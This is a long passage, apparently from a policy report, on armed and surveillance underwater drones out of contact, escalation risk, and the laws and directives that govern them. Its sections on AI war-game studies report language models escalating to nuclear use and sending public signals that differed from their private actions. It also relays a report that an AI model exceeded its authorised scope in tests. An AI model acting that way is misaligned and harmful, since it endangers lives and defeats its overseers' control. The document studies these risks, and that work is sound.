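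The Soviet government didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter, although a threat of certain retaliation can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Horowitz and colleagues report this as a sign that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders instead. The secrecy is only modest evidence for that, because the Soviet Union kept most things about its nuclear forces secret. The officers who said Perimeter had a calming influence also had reason to defend it. Leaders would have switched it on in a crisis, so it would have added danger at the worst time, even if it made them more patient.

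Little is publicly known about what Russia has now. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists three launchers for a system called Sirena-M, in service since 2022, which carries a "command and control module" instead of a warhead. A missile like that could do the same job as Perimeter's broadcasting rockets, but we can't infer from its existence how Russia would decide to fire it. Russia has also kept the option of launching early. Its 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and according to Kristensen and colleagues, it can launch its silo and submarine missiles within minutes.

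### Which states are likeliest to automate

States that are confident they could retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to be more willing to take them if it thinks it would lose most of its weapons in a first strike. Such a state may want automated warning, uncrewed platforms that can stay out longer, or a launch system that needs fewer people, even if it knows the dangers, because it may think being defenceless is worse.

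Soviet and Russian behaviour fits this argument. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared that an attack would kill its leadership, and Putin presented Poseidon as a response to missile defence. According to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. China is investing in AI to help commanders recognise an attack quickly. American officials worry more about false alarms.

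The evidence for the argument about insecure states is still thin, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and the two clearest examples come from Moscow. The United States also automated parts of its system while it had a large and secure arsenal. From 1968 a computer network could keep sending launch messages after an attack had destroyed the command centres, provided a person had started it. Later, both the United States and Russia could reportedly give all their missiles new targets within ten seconds. These systems sped up the delivery of decisions made by people, and the argument is more convincing for automation that replaces the decision itself.

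If it is right, a state can unintentionally lead its rival to automate. American missile defences are meant to protect the United States, but they also gave Russia a reason, or at least an excuse, to build a weapon that may be impossible to recall. A large fleet of submarine trackers could have a similar effect on a country that depended on its own submarines.

### Keeping a person in the decision

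In Russia, only Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are thought to have the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. Kristensen and colleagues report that one of the other two must cosign Putin's order. This protects against a sudden decision by Putin alone, though both of the people who could refuse him owe him their jobs.

Having a person in the decision may also add little if that person simply accepts a machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, people made the final decision to fire, but they trusted the system's incorrect identification. Army researchers found that uncritical trust in the automation was widespread among Patriot crews.

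Soviet leaders had a related problem in the early 1980s with VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American power and was supposed to warn them when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' fears. The program turned these reports into numbers, which then seemed to confirm those fears. VRYAN could not launch weapons itself, but its results could have helped persuade Soviet leaders to launch them.

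Poseidon raises a different difficulty for any promise to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. A president could order its launch, an aide could cosign the order, and a submarine crew could check the codes and carry it out. If they changed their minds the next morning, the weapon might still be more than a day from its target and unable to receive a recall order.

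## War games, surveys and tests of AI models

Researchers cannot start a real crisis to see how leaders would react to a submarine that is lost or does not follow orders, so they ask officers, politicians and, more recently, AI models to respond to invented crises. Unlike in a real crisis, they can change one fact, such as whether a downed aircraft had a crew, and keep everything else the same. However, the human participants know that nobody will die. Most of these studies also concern aircraft or nuclear threats, and only some of their results apply to underwater vehicles.

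### A drone or a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such different responses.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 plane whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

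All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. The result is unlikely to be luck, though seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Only one drone team considered going in to recover the wreckage, and only if that would be easy.

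Note-takers recorded players on the drone teams joking about sending Katunia a bill, and one officer saying, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams still worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks, so they proposed responses such as a formal protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. On a team whose scenario included a dead crew, an army colonel said that the gloves were off. Even so, the teams that chose strikes picked targets to limit casualties.

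The games can't separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers, using scenarios that varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose among five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

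This is fairly good evidence that American officers would retaliate less for a lost machine. It is weaker evidence about a large submarine, because the Predator cost about $4 million and the players saw it as nearly disposable. An Orca costs roughly $100 million by GAO's 2022 figures. Price may not matter much, though. The American drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million, but President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

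A bigger difference is that the teams knew who had shot down the aircraft and where it had fallen. The owner of a submarine that had gone silent would at first know only that it had missed a scheduled contact. The games also involved an attack on an unarmed machine, so they don't show how a government would respond if an uncrewed vehicle sank one of its ships.

Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his games were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. He argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to grow into wider wars. That leaves Panter's worry about moral hazard unresolved.

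### Autonomy as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game at the American research organisation RAND in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

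RAND calls the report exploratory. A single game can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether crewed forces would have avoided it. The finding about speed also matters less for slow submarines.

Using autonomy as a signal matters more for vehicles that are out of contact. An admiral can switch a surface ship to a more restrictive setting on the day talks begin, if its radio works. The other side can't see the setting, so the admiral would have to announce the change and admit that submerged vehicles had not yet switched.

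### Silent vehicles in a war over Taiwan

*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day game about long-range underwater vehicles in a war over Taiwan, which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ran in November 2025. The game had a US team, a China team and a control team, and its participants included former US military, intelligence and defence officials, scholars and industry experts. The US team had AI-controlled vehicles that could travel more than 1,000 kilometres, and some could carry explosives. The vehicles stayed silent to avoid detection and relied mainly on plans made before launch.

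In the first turn, China imposed a quarantine on Taiwan, and the US team sent vehicles to watch the area. The US military ran most of them openly, the US government ran a few that it could deny were its own, and researchers and private contractors ran others. These deployments did not change the China team's plans.

In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and then exploded, apparently after being hit by a torpedo or an underwater vehicle. The China team assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases in Taiwan.

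Garlauskas nevertheless lists the vehicles' unclear national origin as an advantage that limits the risk of escalation in a crisis. The game supports this only for surveillance before the shooting starts. After a warship sank, doubt about who was responsible did not make the China team cautious. This fits the earlier argument that leaders can accept an innocent explanation for a trespass more easily than for a sinking.

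The China team also destroyed American vehicles with little concern about escalation, which resembles Lin-Greenberg's finding, but from the attacker's side. The US team lost vehicles in the Taiwan Strait faster than it could replace them. The vehicles did better in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where groups of them attacked and sank Chinese ships.

The leader of the US team found the vehicles useful for getting into position quietly but a poor way to show resolve, because nobody could see them. RAND's players had likewise found crewed systems better for deterrence. The two games had different designs and reached similar conclusions, but two games are not much evidence.

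The teams played *Aquatic Tiger* only once, with vehicles whose abilities the organisers had assumed, and the control team decided how well those vehicles performed. There was no matching game with crewed submarines. Albacore, which develops underwater vehicles, provided money and technical advice, but its staff did not help write the report. The funding probably did not distort the conclusions much, since the report calls the vehicles useful but not decisive.

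The game's most important gap is that it did not explore how anyone would authorise an individual lethal attack. Garlauskas also describes no attempt to cancel an order after a vehicle had left. The game therefore can't show how often such a vehicle would attack on outdated orders, or how players would have explained the mistake to the other side. According to the report, the information behind a decision to fire could be poor. A small vehicle's mast might stand only a metre above the water, in swells of one to two metres, and the vehicle would struggle to judge a target's distance. Its battery would allow only a limited run at high speed.

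Another tabletop game, by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford University, dealt with collisions between uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols even if China rejected them or agreed and then broke them. The game did not measure whether such protocols would reduce accidents.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

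Schelling's account of bargaining suggests that a state might also use its lack of control as a threat. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea for nuclear weapons in three survey experiments in Britain about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030.

All respondents first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, with no mention of a nuclear response. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one form, Russian leaders kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on.

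The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form of the threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. Its text omitted a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, so it was a harder test of whether automation mattered. The third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both forms in random order.

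In the first study, 35 percent of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. Making the threat explicit raised that share to 56 percent and lowered support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Outcome | Public, first study | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
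| Willingness to cross the line | Share "strongly opposed" was 20% instead of 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The second study gave similar results, except that automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line. By contrast, automation did not make MPs think a nuclear attack was more likely, but it did make them less willing to risk one.

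Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine. The second explanation could also apply to a submarine with conventional weapons, since a minister could say that nobody had been able to order it to stop.

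Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automation can make nuclear threats more effective in some circumstances, which may tempt states to adopt it. They don't recommend that any state do so, and they consider the incentive somewhat limited because the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia in the first study. They made people see it as more dangerous, increased support for much higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly increase these effects.

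The result for MPs deserves some caution. A difference of 9 percentage points among 117 people is about ten MPs, and their survey answers may differ from how they would vote with missiles on alert. Respondents were also told that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was active, so they had little reason to suspect a bluff. A hidden submarine can't offer that confirmation.

Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which some groups could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of these groups launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that can break into a communications link may therefore be tempted to strike.

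### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also had large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, play through crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five widely available models into a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear, and none de-escalated over a whole simulation. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. Companies have since replaced these models several times, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

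The same paper describes later tests in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when told to play the United States. Escalation therefore depends on the model and its assigned role, so the claim that "AI escalates" is too broad to be useful.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts. In its scenario, a new autonomous weapon misfires in the Taiwan Strait and causes Chinese casualties, and the players recommend what the United States should do next. This is closer to the problem of vehicles out of contact, because the weapon does something its owner did not intend. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario could alter their choices.

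A game in December 2024 had the opposite result. The National Security Institute at George Mason University had human players and an AI system each act as the US National Security Council during a Taiwan crisis. Jaffer and Jones report in *Artificial Instinct* that the humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The humans also shifted their attention from immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns, whereas the AI's priorities stayed essentially the same. Such steadiness might stop a vehicle from overreacting to a provocation, but could also keep it from noticing that its orders no longer made sense.

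Payne's own experiment, from February 2026, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

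No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the violence. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95 percent of the games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons less often than that, and full-scale nuclear war was rare.

Deadlines changed how well the models did. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Each of these figures is based on only four to eight games. Still, Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Testing only without deadlines would have missed this change. An uncrewed vehicle also faces deadlines, such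 as the last day it has enough energy to get home.

Payne's game also included accidents, in which a model's chosen action was occasionally replaced with a more aggressive one and only that model was told it was an accident. A government would be in a similar position if its submarine attacked on orders that had since been withdrawn, because it would have to explain to its adversary that it had not intended the attack.

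Payne ran all his games in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether prompts in another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained, because their training text in that language carries different cultural associations. If the language of a question can change the answer, a navy would have to test a model exactly as it planned to use it.

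### From a written crisis to a vehicle's software

A model's choices in these games are weak evidence about what an uncrewed submarine would do. Furgolle describes current underwater vehicles as largely pre-programmed, and a vehicle that follows a fixed list of responses will not improvise a bluff. The games would be more relevant if a navy installed a language model to plan missions, but Payne's models played heads of state who could choose nuclear war, while a submarine's software would control a torpedo at most and might be forbidden to fire it.

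A written scenario also supplies facts that a vehicle would have to work out for itself. When the text says that a Chinese frigate has sunk a coast guard vessel, the model doesn't have to tell the frigate from a fishing boat or allow for a possible 400-metre error in its position. Even if a model chose wisely in every written crisis, it could still attack the wrong ship because its sonar software had misidentified it. The vehicle's task matters too, since a model that escalated wildly when playing a president might be harmless if the vehicle only mapped the seabed.

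Researchers' design choices also affect the results. If the rules require a move every turn, the game can't show how often a model would have waited, which is most of what a patrolling vehicle does. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russian team. The designers had given the AI weights for Russian priorities and limits on escalation, so any restraint it showed came partly from those settings. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and repeat controlled games before drawing conclusions.

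A more useful test would run the vehicle's complete software in a simulator. Testers could feed it real sonar recordings, let its position drift, block some contacts and withdraw its orders halfway through, then count how often it attacked without valid permission. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happened in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, they would need about 3,000 runs with no such attack (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). A computer could complete that many runs, but no navy could send a vehicle on 3,000 three-month patrols. Like sea trials, the simulations would miss anything the testers had not thought of.

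### How long an agent can work alone

General AI agents that work on computers have improved quickly. To measure their progress, the organisation METR gives models tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The true figure could be well above 16 hours, because METR considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives 3 hours and 6 minutes as the task length at which the same model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

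These hours measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a system can run unattended. A 90-day patrol is therefore not a 90-day task, because the vehicle spends most of that time holding a course. It would face a few difficult decisions, each of which might take an officer only minutes.

Reliability on short tasks therefore matters more than the headline figure. As a rough illustration, suppose that the chance of success, p, falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of task length, t, increases. The two published figures then give

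ln(p/(1 − p)) = −0.585 × log₂(t/16 hours)

On this curve, the model would succeed on 95 percent of tasks that take about 29 minutes and 99 percent of tasks that take about 4 minutes. If a vehicle faced one four-minute decision a day, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of getting every decision right over 90 days would be 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 percent. This estimate extrapolates far from two numbers, and METR's tasks are mostly computer work, not seamanship. Newer models probably do better. Most mistakes on a patrol would be minor, such as an unnecessary report, but a single serious mistake by an armed vehicle could start a crisis.

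An agent can also complete its task by doing something its owner never allowed. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that a developer can't assume a more capable model will respect its limits. But the evidence is second-hand and concerns an agent working on computers, so it can't show how often a submarine would leave its patrol area.

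On a vehicle, the equivalent would be a planning system that routed the vehicle through waters its commander had closed to it. A separate, simpler program could block any route through those waters, though it would still depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position. OpenAI could respond to its test results by not releasing the model, but a navy that found the same behavior in software already on patrol would have to wait for the vehicle's next contact to change it.

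## Rules that apply when contact is lost

Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour once it is in service. This rule, from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no time limit for reprogramming and doesn't account for the wait until a submerged vehicle's next contact.

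Few of the laws and policies that might govern such a vehicle cover long periods without contact. Officials and diplomats wrote most of them for other things, such as mines, crewed ships or aircraft in radio contact.

### The lost-communications sentence

The earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did address lost contact. Both versions distinguish semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated. The 2012 version required designers to keep semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking new targets if communications failed. Under this rule, a vehicle sent to sink a particular frigate could not choose another ship to attack if it lost contact.

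The 2023 version drops that sentence, but its definitions preserve most of the effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from a special review by senior officials only if its designers don't intend it to operate as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A vehicle programmed to find its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it needs the review.

The 2012 sentence was not an absolute ban either, because senior officials could still approve a weapon that didn't comply. But the old rule covered how the weapon would behave when its link failed, while the new definition depends on what its designers intend. If a programming error made a vehicle treat a lost link as permission to attack more ships, that would have broken an explicit design requirement in 2012. Now it would fall under a general duty to minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing the risk of unintended attacks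 to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, so a careful tester would check for this error, but a less careful one could miss it more easily than under the old wording.

### Time, area and human judgment

The 2023 directive requires enough testing to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operators. The 2012 version mentioned only time. A weapon that can't stay within both limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A submerged vehicle can't get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

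The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could intend a vehicle to hunt for 60 days across 10,000 square miles. The glossary doesn't define "engagement", but it defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against something commanders or operators did not mean to target. This suggests that an engagement is the attack itself. If so, the limits don't cover the weeks the vehicle spends out of contact beforehand.

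The directive also doesn't cover changes in the commander's intentions. Suppose the vehicle that left port on Monday had been armed, with orders to attack any submarine leaving the bay. An attack on Wednesday would match what its commander intended on Monday but contradict what he intended by Tuesday afternoon. Officials could close this gap by requiring an expiry time on every permission to attack.

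The limit on area leaves a vehicle that rarely gets a position fix with less usable space than the limit suggests. With the fixed drift assumed earlier, the position error reaches 3.6 kilometres after 72 hours. To be sure of staying inside a square 20 kilometres on each side, the vehicle would have to keep its estimated position at least 3.6 kilometres from every edge. That leaves a square 12.8 kilometres on each side, or 41 percent of the area.

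The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander can exercise judgment before the vehicle leaves, by choosing its targets, area and mission length after studying how it performed in tests. The requirement does not call for a person to approve each attack or watch it happen.

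The directive does require realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, a legal review, and training that teaches operators what the weapon can't do. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. One of the department's ethical principles for AI calls for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A navy could argue that it meets the last two requirements with an order sent at the next contact or a timer aboard. A critic could reply that operators don't really have the ability to switch a weapon off if doing so takes 14 days. The wording allows either reading, so much depends on the officials who review the weapon.

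### Applying the directive to three vehicles

The table applies the 2023 text to three submarines that are each out of contact for days at a time.

| Vehicle | Status under the directive | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed surveillance submarine | Not covered | No |
| Submarine that may attack only a target selected before departure | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Submarine that chooses targets within an area | Autonomous weapon | Before formal development and again before fielding |

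The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it places no limit on how long a surveillance submarine stays silent or whom it follows. That is reasonable for a policy on weapons, but an unarmed vehicle may still help to choose a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, a surveillance submarine could fall under the directive if it passed its sonar contacts to such software.

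The submarine with a pre-selected target counts as semi-autonomous even though its software may find, track and identify the target and decide when to fire. Its operator must choose an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, because a type of submarine is too broad. The selection doesn't expire, so a vehicle could spend 60 days under an order to sink one frigate without counting as an autonomous weapon.

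It could also sink the wrong ship. Suppose the frigate stays in port, 50 other ships pass, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for the frigate. The chance of at least one mistake is 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The vehicle would still count as semi-autonomous, because its designers intended it to attack only the frigate, so the special review would not apply. Ordinary testing ought to catch such a high error rate, though.

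The submarine that chooses its own targets gets much closer review, and two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at each stage. They approve a kind of weapon, not each patrol. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. The contact interval is not on that list, so if the officials approved the weapon assuming it would make contact every 12 hours, a fleet commander might later choose 72 hours and argue that nothing on the list had changed. The deputy secretary can also waive the special review for urgent military need.

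The 2023 version added an exemption from the review for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against objects such as incoming torpedoes. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, so it would not cover a submarine that fired back on its own while out of contact.

The 2023 directive also excludes mines but doesn't define them. It presumably wouldn't cover an anchored weapon like CAPTOR, even though CAPTOR selected its own targets. If a vehicle travels to a chosen spot, settles on the seabed and waits a month for a submarine, its makers could avoid two senior reviews by calling it a mobile mine. It is also unclear whether the directive applies to Orca when it lays mines, since the vehicle would be armed in the ordinary sense but the directive doesn't cover its weapons.

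### Changes in Washington

As of March 2026, the policy had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

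Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued it by late November, though this doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Nobody can monitor a vehicle that sends no data, so even this looser standard is hard for an underwater patrol to meet. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

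Congress may impose stricter rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a method of intervention or termination, and send their controllers adequate monitoring data. Taken literally, these requirements would rule out armed patrols that last for days without contact. The Pentagon could answer that a timer is a method of termination and a report every three days is adequate data. Congress would have to set a maximum time between contacts to prevent that argument.

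The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A repository might help more than another general principle, because we have so little evidence about how these vehicles behave. It would help outsiders only if the Pentagon published some of it.

The Pentagon also needs staff to apply its rules. Directive 3000.09 relies on a wider plan for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. In February the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised positions, which left few people to work out difficult cases such as this one. These figures do not show that any particular weapon was badly tested.

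### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

The 1907 *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* deals more directly with weapons that nobody controls. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. Other articles require states to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and to remove their mines when the war ends. The United States ratified the convention in 1909 and it came into force in January 1910, according to the treaty record.

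The convention therefore lets a mine stay dangerous for months if it remains in one place, but for an hour at most if it drifts. An armed UUV is more like a drifting mine, because nobody can be sure where it has gone since its last contact. If the one-hour limit applied to UUVs, one that made contact every 72 hours could attack for only 1.4 percent of its patrol. At 3 knots, it would travel 3 nautical miles while armed, out of 216 between contacts.

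Unlike a drifting contact mine, which explodes against whatever touches it, a UUV can avoid a fishing boat and return to base when its patrol ends. If the UUV were one-tenth as likely as a mine to hit the wrong vessel in any given hour, it could stay armed for ten hours at the same total risk as a mine armed for one. But a UUV also searches for targets and may carry several torpedoes, so it could be more dangerous per hour. No public data would let a navy calculate the right time limit.

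The word "control" is another difficulty. A sailor who throws a drifting mine overboard loses control of it at once. A UUV's owner could claim to control it throughout the patrol because it follows a program, and then the hour would never begin. A more sensible test is whether anyone can stop the vehicle, because a torpedo that follows its program correctly is no less dangerous to a ship's crew.

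The convention would not bind a navy that used such vehicles, because it covers only automatic contact mines. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article, notes that the convention excludes even modern influence mines, which respond to a ship's sound or magnetism without being touched. The article also finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, partly because a clause makes it binding only if every state fighting the war has joined. But the article concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states regularly do and accept as binding.

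One hour is probably the wrong limit for a submarine, but it still makes sense for the danger to end automatically some time after control is lost. Giving UUVs a permission to attack that lapses some time after each contact would apply this principle.

### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and its crew must be under military discipline. A navy can easily paint marks on a UUV and have an officer command it from shore, but the crew requirement is harder to meet.

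Lawyers who favour warship status can argue that remote operators are the crew. The crew requirement was meant to separate navies from private raiders and to ensure that somebody answered for the ship's conduct, and an officer at a console can do that. The argument works well for a boat that a pilot steers by radio but much less well for a submarine that nobody has steered for two weeks, though its owner could still name the officer who wrote its orders.

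Whether a UUV counts as a warship matters in war because, under the traditional law of the sea, only warships may attack enemy ships or stop merchant vessels. A navy could avoid the problem by treating the UUV as a weapon of the ship that launched it, like a torpedo, but this description doesn't fit an Orca well, because it leaves from a pier and may be away for 90 days. The law is unsettled, and governments with armed UUVs will probably choose whichever description lets them use the vehicles.

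Immunity from seizure in peacetime depends less on having a crew. On the high seas, the 1982 convention protects warships and other ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government work. An uncrewed survey vehicle could qualify if it counts as a ship, but the convention doesn't define the word. After China took the American glider in 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel". China returned it without accepting that description, so the incident didn't settle whether such vehicles are immune.

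The rules for foreign territorial seas assume that somebody can answer the coastal state. Submarines and "other underwater vehicles" must travel on the surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea, which usually extends 12 nautical miles from shore. If a foreign warship breaks the coastal state's rules and ignores a request to comply, the coastal state may tell it to leave. A UUV with a navigation error might not detect that it had entered, and wouldn't be able to interpret a radio message even if its antenna were up. The coastal state would then have to decide whether the vessel was hostile or lost. The owner would be responsible for any damage in either case.

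In war, an enemy may capture or sink a military UUV whether or not it counts as a warship, because state vessels have immunity against other governments in peacetime but not against an opponent in battle.

### An attack ordered weeks earlier

Suppose a commander approves a target on 1 May, a ceasefire begins on 10 May, and the vehicle sinks a ship on 12 May. The state that owns the vehicle would almost certainly be responsible for the attack. Under general international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their instructions, so it could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the order predated the ceasefire. It might owe compensation even if no individual had committed a crime.

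Holding the commander personally responsible would be harder. Courts judge an officer on what he knew when he acted, and the order may have been lawful on 1 May. But the law of war also requires commanders to cancel an attack when they learn the target is no longer lawful. This commander learned that on 10 May but couldn't cancel. He could argue that the law doesn't require the impossible. A prosecutor could answer that the commander knew about the contact interval when he sent the vehicle, and could have chosen a shorter one or set the permission to expire.

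Older rules gave some protection to people who had not heard about a ceasefire. Under the 1907 regulations on land war, an armistice takes effect when the parties notify their forces or on a date they have fixed. A captain who missed the message, as Klusmeier claimed to have done in 1945, could say that he had not been notified. The officer responsible for a UUV knows about the ceasefire and knows that the vehicle has not received the message. His best defence may be to warn the other side, though this reveals the vehicle's patrol area.

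Directive 3000.09 places the duty of care on those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon. That includes the commander and probably the officer who set the contact interval, but it does not clearly include the programmer, whose responsibility would depend on contracts, testing rules and ordinary law.

### Orders written for later

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt has proposed a written "advance control directive" that would authorise an autonomous system's actions before it sets out. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment to accept if they can no longer speak for themselves. She intended it for operations that move too fast for people to follow and for those that move too slowly for anyone to stay attentive throughout, a group that includes underwater patrols.

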